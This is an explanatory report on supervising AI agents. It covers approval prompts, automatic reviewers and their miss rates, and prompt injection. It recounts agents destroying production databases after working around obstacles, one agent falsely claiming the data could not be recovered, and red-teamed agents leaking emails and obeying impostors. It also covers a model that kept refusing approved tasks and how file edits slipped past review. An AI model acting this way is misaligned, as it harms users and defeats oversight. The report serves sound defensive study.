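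Whether an agent should stop for a check partway through a task depends partly on how reliable it is. As a simplified example, suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, any mistake spoils the later steps, and repeated steps always succeed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat 4.1 steps on average. An extra check halfway through reduces this to 2.6 steps and saves about 30 seconds, so it is worthwhile if it takes the user ten seconds. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the same check saves only about five seconds, which is less than it takes the user.

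In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks during the task, rather than a single check at the end, cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

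The agents made a mistake in six of each participant's seven tasks, so the method would save people less time with a more reliable agent. It also considers only time. This suits a shopping cart that someone can refill, but a wrong payment may take two seconds to make and weeks to recover. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work. For a refund, the most important check comes just before the payment, even if a schedule based on time alone would put it elsewhere.

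### Several agents, one person

Whether an agent should ask also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. If one employee supervises ten agents, a question from one can delay the other nine. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that each lack one piece of information. Each agent can search existing records for it, ask a person who also answers the other agents' questions, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

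Searching becomes less promising with every failure, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Let r be the initial probability that they do, and s the probability that one search finds the answer if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = rs(1 − s)ᵏ / [1 − r + r(1 − s)ᵏ]

In an example with r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and about 2% after five. An agent that has already asked should keep searching while it waits, as long as the chance of success times the combined cost of the answer and the expected wait exceeds the cost of a search. In the example, the agent should stop searching after five failures. If a search succeeds before the answer arrives, the agent withdraws its question.

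It can be better for an agent to ask earlier when it has other work to do. If it still has prices to compare, for example, it can send its question immediately and compare them while it waits, whereas an agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging an agent by how rarely it asks.

The person also has to choose which agent's question to answer first. Wang and colleagues use three tasks to show that no method of scoring each question and answering the highest-scoring one is always best, whether the score is based on urgency or on the chance that the agent will find the answer itself. Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can settle it.

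| Questions waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer C. A and B are the same in both rows, so a method that scores each agent separately would rank them the same way both times and be wrong once.

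Wang and colleagues' policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and uses those estimates to decide who should search, work or ask. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. That average was 18% lower than for always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than for searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than for asking in random order.

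They also tested the policy with real language-model agents on purchasing tasks. Coordination helped when the person was rarely available, but when the person was always available and searches were expensive, the policy did no better than always asking. The model assumes that all answers and records found are correct, and that agents never act on a guess. Real records can be out of date, so the refund agent should check the date of any policy it finds.

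### Permission as a fixed limit

If the cost of asking rises when people are busy, Horvitz's rule lets agents act on weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. This may be reasonable for small decisions, but suppose the Christmas delay raises the shop's cost of asking from $2 to $200. The threshold for a $2,000 refund would then fall from 0.999 to 0.90, and the agent could start refunding cameras without asking because its supervisors were busy.

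Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, argue that no benefit, however large, should justify an agent acting without authorization. If acting without permission only carries a penalty, an agent will do it whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty. The agent also estimates that gain itself, so if it is overconfident or a customer has misled it, its estimate could exceed any fixed penalty.

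In their alternative, the system first rules out every action that lacks permission or whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a set limit. It then chooses the most valuable remaining option. A permission ledger records what the agent may do, to what, for which purpose and until when. The ledger changes only when the system verifies that someone has given, changed or withdrawn consent. If an employee has approved every camera refund this month, the agent may predict that they will probably approve the next one, but it still has to ask, which can be allowed even when paying the refund isn't.

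The argument for this design is based on reasoning rather than an experiment. The limit on severe losses also depends on the agent's own risk estimates, so poor calibration can weaken that limit. However, an overconfident agent can't change the ledger.

A fixed limit will sometimes block an action that would have helped. For example, an agent might notice a data leak overnight and have no authority to stop it. The shop can prepare by giving the agent permission in advance to suspend the affected export and call an employee. That is safer than letting the agent decide during an emergency which limits still apply.

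### What should trigger a pause

Agents' confidence is unreliable, so the shop needs triggers for stopping that don't depend on it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes "informed abstention", in which the software blocks the next tool call, identifies the unmet condition and starts a specific process for resolving it. The paper lists three kinds of unmet condition.

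| What is missing | Example at the shop | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the action requires | The customer has two orders and hasn't identified the damaged one | Ask for that detail only |
| Confirmation of the current state | The payment system timed out, so the refund may or may not have gone through | Make one limited check, then hand the case to an employee if the doubt remains |
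| Authority for this action | A camera refund is above the agent's ceiling | Prepare the refund, state its effect and request approval |

The second case is easy to overlook. An agent that treats a timeout as a failure and tries again could refund the customer twice.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in staff administration and computer operations. In 120 tasks the agent lacked something it needed, and in the other 24 it had everything, including permission. They compared agents without special instructions, agents with written instructions to pause, and agents whose tool calls passed through checks in the surrounding software.

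Written instructions made some agents almost useless. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 permitted tasks without the instructions but only one with them, because it kept refusing even after the user had given approval. With the software checks, it completed 22. Across all seven models, the checks led to a block or warning in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous tasks, and the agents completed 75% to 92% of the permitted ones. The models are old and there were only 24 permitted tasks, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast between instructions and checks.

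Software can easily detect an empty field or an amount above a ceiling. It is harder to tell whether a customer's "go ahead" covers this particular action, and the experiment used a separate model to judge that. The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring employees to approve a specific order and amount with a button.

### What a good escalation message contains

A question is useful only if its answer resolves some uncertainty. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models relying on prompting alone either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They got better results by training a model to ask questions whose answers made the correct result more likely.

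For the half-delivered gift, a message such as "I'm unsure about this order. How should I proceed?" would force the employee to investigate the whole case again. A better message would be:

> Two people each paid $40 for a set of two bowls (order 5512), and only one bowl arrived. The courier's record confirms this. Our rules allow a $40 refund but don't cover shared gifts. Should I refund $20 to each buyer, or $40 to Ms Okafor, who reported the problem? I haven't paid anything yet and won't until you choose. Ms Okafor expects a reply by 5 p.m. tomorrow.

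The employee can answer this in a few seconds. The message contains the decision to be made, the evidence, the reason the agent can't decide alone and the effect of each choice. It also includes what has already happened, because the employee may otherwise assume that the agent stopped before doing anything. The deadline helps the employee decide which waiting question to answer first. If nobody answers in time, the agent can tell Ms Okafor about the delay without treating silence as approval.

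The agent should send the message before the first step that would be hard to undo. In the flight example, it should have raised the contradictory instructions while the customer still had a reservation. The message should also link to the photographs and payment records, so the employee doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. A figure such as "92% confident" belongs in the message only if the shop has compared the agent's past estimates with what happened.

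Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also recommend keeping a record of every pause, with the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the step taken to resolve it and the outcome. Without one, it can be hard to tell an agent that stopped for a good reason from one that crashed. The shop can also use these records to have the agent ask fewer questions. If employees split the refund equally in nearly every case of a shared gift, the managers can add that to the refund rules, so the agent no longer needs to ask.

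## Does a person's approval make an agent's actions safer?

The shop holds every $2,000 refund until an employee clicks "approve". This is an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. It protects the shop only if the employee notices when a refund is wrong.

Long before language models existed, research on automation gave reasons to doubt that a person's approval makes a system safer. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator keeps, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. Later studies found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and show automation bias, a tendency to accept its suggestions even when they are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to agents.

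Nearly every action an agent asks to take is harmless, so a person who approves without looking is nearly always right and has little reason to look next time. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone shows little about how carefully they review requests, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe. The ways users avoid prompts are more informative. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which allows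 practically any action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these 105, the user had let actions be approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

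### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested human review directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

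The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared them with its automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

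The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is strong evidence that people answering a stream of prompts miss obvious dangers, but the exact rate may differ in other settings. The testers weren't working on their own code, and someone who could lose a real customer database might look harder, but subtler commands might get past even more people. The decline over a session may be partly because the testers who got through 50 prompts were quick to click from the start.

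The comparison also leaves out safe commands, so a useless reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic had tested ordinary actions separately when it built the reviewer, and found that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 such actions by the company's own staff.

### Real sessions and outside evidence

Anthropic looked for the same difference in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose accounts had agreed to share data. A model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the automatic reviewer decides.

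Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so these percentages don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if serious harm were equally common in both modes. Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

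Anthropic used these results to justify changing Claude Code's default to auto mode. The mode began as an optional research preview, announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations with a special configuration for health data, where they start with manual approval. Users and administrators can choose manual approval instead.

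Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents work for longer. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, written the day after the experiment was published, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted its main conclusion and agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions, and would rather give agents no access to data or tools that could do harm.

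In an independent survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) also found that many often approve coding agents' actions without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't necessarily review actions carefully, and code review can miss an action such as reading a secret file, which may leave no trace in the code.

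Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review. These findings are self-reported and come from volunteers rather than a representative sample, but they make it harder to dismiss Anthropic's result as a product of its test environment.

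### What a weak check is worth

The earlier rule for asking needs an adjustment when the person catches only a fraction d of wrong actions. With p still the probability that the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of asking, a check is worth its cost only when:

d(1 − p)L > c

Asking therefore costs more than it saves once p exceeds 1 − c/(dL). The table gives this threshold for the refund desk, where each question costs $2 of an employee's time.

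| Share of wrong refunds the check catches | $40 refund | $2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 89%, the automatic reviewer's rate in the experiment | 0.944 | 0.9989 |
| 13.6%, the testers' overall rate | 0.63 | 0.993 |
| 5%, the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts | Never pays | 0.98 |

Even if every $40 refund were wrong, reviewers who caught 5% of the errors would save an average of only $2 per refund, which is what it costs to ask them.

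The lower thresholds are a reason to improve the check, or to keep the agent away from camera refunds until the shop has a better one. They don't justify letting the agent act alone, because it is no more accurate in the third row than in the first. Suppose p is 0.993 for a camera refund. The expected loss is $14 if nobody checks the refund. An employee who catches 13.6% of wrong refunds reduces that loss by only about $1.90, while a check that caught 89% would reduce it by about $12.50.

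A cheaper check also helps. If an automatic check cost two cents and caught 89% of wrong refunds, it would be worth running on a $40 refund until p passed 0.9994, ignoring any correct refunds it blocked. Almost no agent could be shown to be that accurate.

The shop shouldn't assume that its own employees catch 13.6%. Someone who handles ten camera claims a month, with the order and photographs on the screen, may do far better than a tester on their fiftieth prompt. The shop can find out by slipping invented bad claims into the employee's queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the employee approves.

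### Fewer prompts, with more in them

If people stop looking because they get too many prompts, one remedy is to send fewer. OpenAI does this by letting its agent act freely inside a sandbox and reviewing only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, using 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. An automatic reviewer allowed 713 of them and refused seven. The agent then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

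Cutting the number of prompts from 720 to three would give a person more time for each. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when they had answered few prompts. The number of prompts can't explain those early approvals, so reducing it can't prevent them. What the prompt shows probably matters too.

Most approval prompts from coding agents show the command and leave the user to work out its effects. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This is only an association, and careful developers may both inspect comparisons and review risky actions closely. But a comparison gives the user something concrete to check.

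*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a copy of the environment. A reviewing model then gets a short report of which files changed and what data left the machine, and the system rolls back any blocked command. The method produced fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems on two benchmarks. A person could use the same kind of report. The shop can't test a payment in a copy of somebody's bank account, but its approval prompt can show the exact ledger entry, the customer's earlier refunds and whether the returned camera has arrived.

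The shop should not reduce prompts by letting software learn from past approvals and stop asking about actions that people always allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. If so, a system trained on those approvals would stop asking about actions that employees had allowed without paying attention.

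### Approving the plan

An agent can also ask less often by showing people its whole plan and carrying out the steps once they agree. Users seem to take plans more seriously. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of its requests for single actions.

The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a user can reject a safe plan for being too elaborate or for solving the wrong problem. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, about 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or took the wrong direction, compared with 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Similarly, in Anthropic's own usage records, the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Reviewing a plan suits this kind of supervision because the person can compare the plan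 with what they wanted, but it is less suited to catching a dangerous detail that the agent adds at the twentieth step.

Experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues review. But an agent may depart from its plan when a tool fails. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A plan would not have shown the user this step, because Claude took it only in response to the failure. The automatic reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. After a user approves a plan, Claude Code offers to continue either in auto mode or with manual approval of each edit, so some check on the actions remains.

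People may also agree with a plan because the agent argued for it well. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) a dataset to analyse with a coding agent. The participants had to make four analytical decisions and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

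Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's leanings on those decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more popular recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. More than half the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

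Both options were defensible, so nobody approved a mistake, and following good advice can be reasonable. The trial was small, and two of its three authors work for Anthropic. But it suggests that a plan can look like the expert's own judgement even when a coin flip largely decided it. For important choices, the agent could present two options with the arguments for each and ask the person to choose before it recommends one.

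### Reviewing the finished work

Coding agents also let people review the result instead of approving each action. This avoids most interruptions and works well when any mistake would show up in the result. It can't help with an action that has already done harm or left no trace in the result.

People often miss a fault even when it is in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a defect that the checks didn't detect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

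Reviewers readily identified the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28 (39%). They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence would therefore have been almost useless to a manager trying to judge whether the code worked.

Time and skill made more difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time went on the repair itself. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. People with more experience of AI agents did no better.

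A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the order of the tasks differed, but the results fit the older finding that people relax when a system works.

The shop can ask an employee to decide a random sample of small refunds without seeing what the agent decided. This takes longer than asking whether the agent's decisions look right, but it makes the employee examine the evidence. This check suits small refunds because a mistake found the next day does little harm.

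### Letting another model review

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, so it avoids the decline that Anthropic saw in its testers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's version worked at launch:

1. Ordinary software allows actions that only read or search, and file edits inside the project folder.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast model that answers only "block" or "allow" and leans towards blocking.
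3. If the fast model blocks an action, a second stage examines it again with more careful reasoning and makes the final decision.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions. These restrictions make the reviewer harder to manipulate, but if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that name in the records or made it up.

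Returning blocked actions to the agent, instead of stopping it, makes false alarms less disruptive. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 100 safe actions has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, so stopping every time would soon bring back the interruptions. The drawback is that the agent can try again after a block. If a reviewer missed 11% of dangerous actions and its mistakes were independent, an agent that tried three versions of the same action would get one through about 30% of the time. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, and the limit on repeated blocks restricts how long it can keep trying.

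Published miss rates vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's early evaluation, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

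OpenAI's automated reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and automated tests have still misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and that it can't see what the agent does inside the sandbox. They published no comparable test of human reviewers.

An independent test found a much higher miss rate on cases designed to be hard. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as to cancel "the stale jobs" when some belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of the agent's 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 safe ones.

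In 51 of the 115 misses, the reviewer never saw the action, because the agent edited a file inside the project folder and auto mode allowed such edits without review. An agent that can't run the command to cancel a job may get the same result by deleting the job from a list in a file. The reviewer also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did see. Ji and colleagues say that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also ran it in the spring, on an older model and before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Anthropic did so with help from the safety company Apollo Research, and the miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

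The refund desk should test the reviewer on the shop's own ambiguous cases and make sure the reviewer checks every action that can trigger a payment. If the agent can cause a refund by changing an order's status to "returned", checking only calls to the payment tool isn't enough.

### Where a person should still look

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. The testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment were clicking through dozens of prompts, which is a different job from examining one planned change to a live database. The advice makes sense if the automatic reviewer handles routine actions, leaving the person time for the few that could do lasting damage.

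The person approving an agent's actions needs to do more than click a button. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate points of friction, rotating reviewers before their attention fades, and maintaining the skills that review requires. They also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

When a customer returns a camera, the shop could have the employee open the box, enter the serial number and record the camera's condition before the agent's recommendation appears. The software would compare the serial number with the order before the employee decided. Ten such inspections a month take little time, and an employee can't complete one by clicking "approve" out of habit. This matters more if the shop would blame the employee for a bad refund.

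## Why do bounded tasks go out of bounds, and what keeps them within?

An agent's instructions define its task, but its logins and tools determine what it can reach. The shop might tell its refund agent to work on one order at a time, yet give it the database login that employees use, which opens every order and every customer's address. Nobody notices the difference while the work goes smoothly, but it matters when the agent meets an obstacle, because software that chooses its own steps may try to get round it with whatever access it has.

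### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

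1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It met a credential mismatch, which means that some login details didn't match.
3. Instead of reporting the problem, it chose to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
4. It searched for an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
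5. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume had the same name in staging and production, according to Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.
6. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The production database disappeared, along with the backups attached to the same volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

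When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its own safety rules. It wrote this after the event, so the explanation may be plausible without being the real cause. The rule it quoted covered only destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so deleting a storage volume broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. People who write rules for agents can't list every harmful action in advance.

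The agent deleted storage to fix a login problem without checking what the storage held. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the harm, but whether Crane could have created one is disputed. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and admits that the setup process made it easy to choose the broadest kind. Crane objects that the tokens can't be limited by type of action. Both may be right, because a token confined to the production environment could still have deleted production storage.

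Delayed deletion would have been nearly as good. Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by other software took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to those deletions too.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday from its disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). But Crane had already waited more than 30 hours. Other customers couldn't count on the same recovery. When one of them lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

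Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, while Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their roles in the incident.

### The Replit deletion

A similar deletion happened nine months earlier. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters.

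The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It should have stopped and asked Lemkin when it found data missing during a freeze. The mistake would have been harmless if the test and live versions of the app had used separate databases, but SaaStr hadn't realised they shared one.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered. That was false, and he restored it himself (Fortune, 2025). An agent's account of the damage therefore needs checking as much as its other work does, especially if believing it would make someone stop trying to recover the data.

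In a post reproduced by NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the databases automatically. Replit's *Production databases* now describes a published app as having its own database. Replit also announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without changing anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

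PocketOS had separate test and production environments, but the agent could pick up a production token while working in the test environment. Separating the databases protects the production database only if the credentials are separate too.

### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

Agents that handle messages can fail in the same way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine, isolated from the researchers' computers, with permanent storage, an email account and access to Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make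 them fail.

In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked Ash to delete the email that contained it. The researcher wasn't Ash's owner. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after looking for alternatives it offered to reset the entire email account. It asked the researcher to confirm, then wiped its own email setup, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

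Ash destroyed its owner's email setup to delete one message, at the request of someone who had no authority over the setup or the message. Ash did ask for approval, but it asked the person who wanted the message deleted. The reset would have failed if the software had accepted changes to the email account only from the owner's verified login.

Shapira and colleagues describe ten more cases. Agents gave strangers a list of 124 emails, and one disclosed a Social Security number inside a forwarded message after refusing to give the number on its own. Another accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files. Two agents talked to each other for at least nine days. Their conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, and a handful of complicated refund requests might use as many, but nothing in the setup would have ended it.

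The paper concludes that the agents lacked a "self-model" that would let them recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. It uses a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, which is different from the five user roles described earlier. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task, and a level 3 agent also recognises when a task is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. The OpenClaw agents had a level 2 understanding of what they were doing but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration.

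The evidence supports a narrower version of this. In ordinary work, the agents asked for detailed instructions so often that it surprised the researchers. They were able to stop and ask, but didn't do so reliably when it mattered. They also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, and another refused to alter stored emails, though it was technically able to. The researchers were looking for examples of failure, not measuring how often it happens, and newer models may do better. Even so, an attacker may need only one success, and these agents had enough access to make it harmful.

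### When an agent reads someone else's instructions

Some of these failures began with a person giving an agent orders directly. In a prompt injection, the orders are in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Conventional programs can keep commands apart from data, but a language model receives the user's instructions and the web page as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues therefore consider prompt injection a structural feature of these agents, not a bug that developers can simply fix. Willison (2026) worries about it more than about agents doing damage by accident.

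The danger is greatest when an agent reads untrusted material, holds private data and can send things out, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". An outsider can then put instructions in the untrusted material that tell the agent to send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but not every other harm. For example, an agent that reads untrusted messages and can make payments might pay the wrong person without leaking any data.

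The refund agent's job involves all three. It reads whatever customers write, looks up orders and addresses, and sends replies. The shop can't remove any of them entirely, but it can tightly limit the second and third. If the agent can open only the order in question and write only to the customer who placed it, a planted instruction can extract at most that customer's own data.

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tested several models on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, making ten attempts at each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

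| Model | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with an automatic reviewer | 0% |
| Claude models, average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, with an automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without the reviewer, so the test can't show how much the reviewer helped them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate was about 70% lower in Auto-review than in Full Access. Its failures were more common in tasks that required using a browser through screenshots.

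Zero successes in 720 attempts is less conclusive than it seems. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so the sample is closer to 72 cases, and by the 3/n rule attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The attacks had also been tuned on an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack to the current one.

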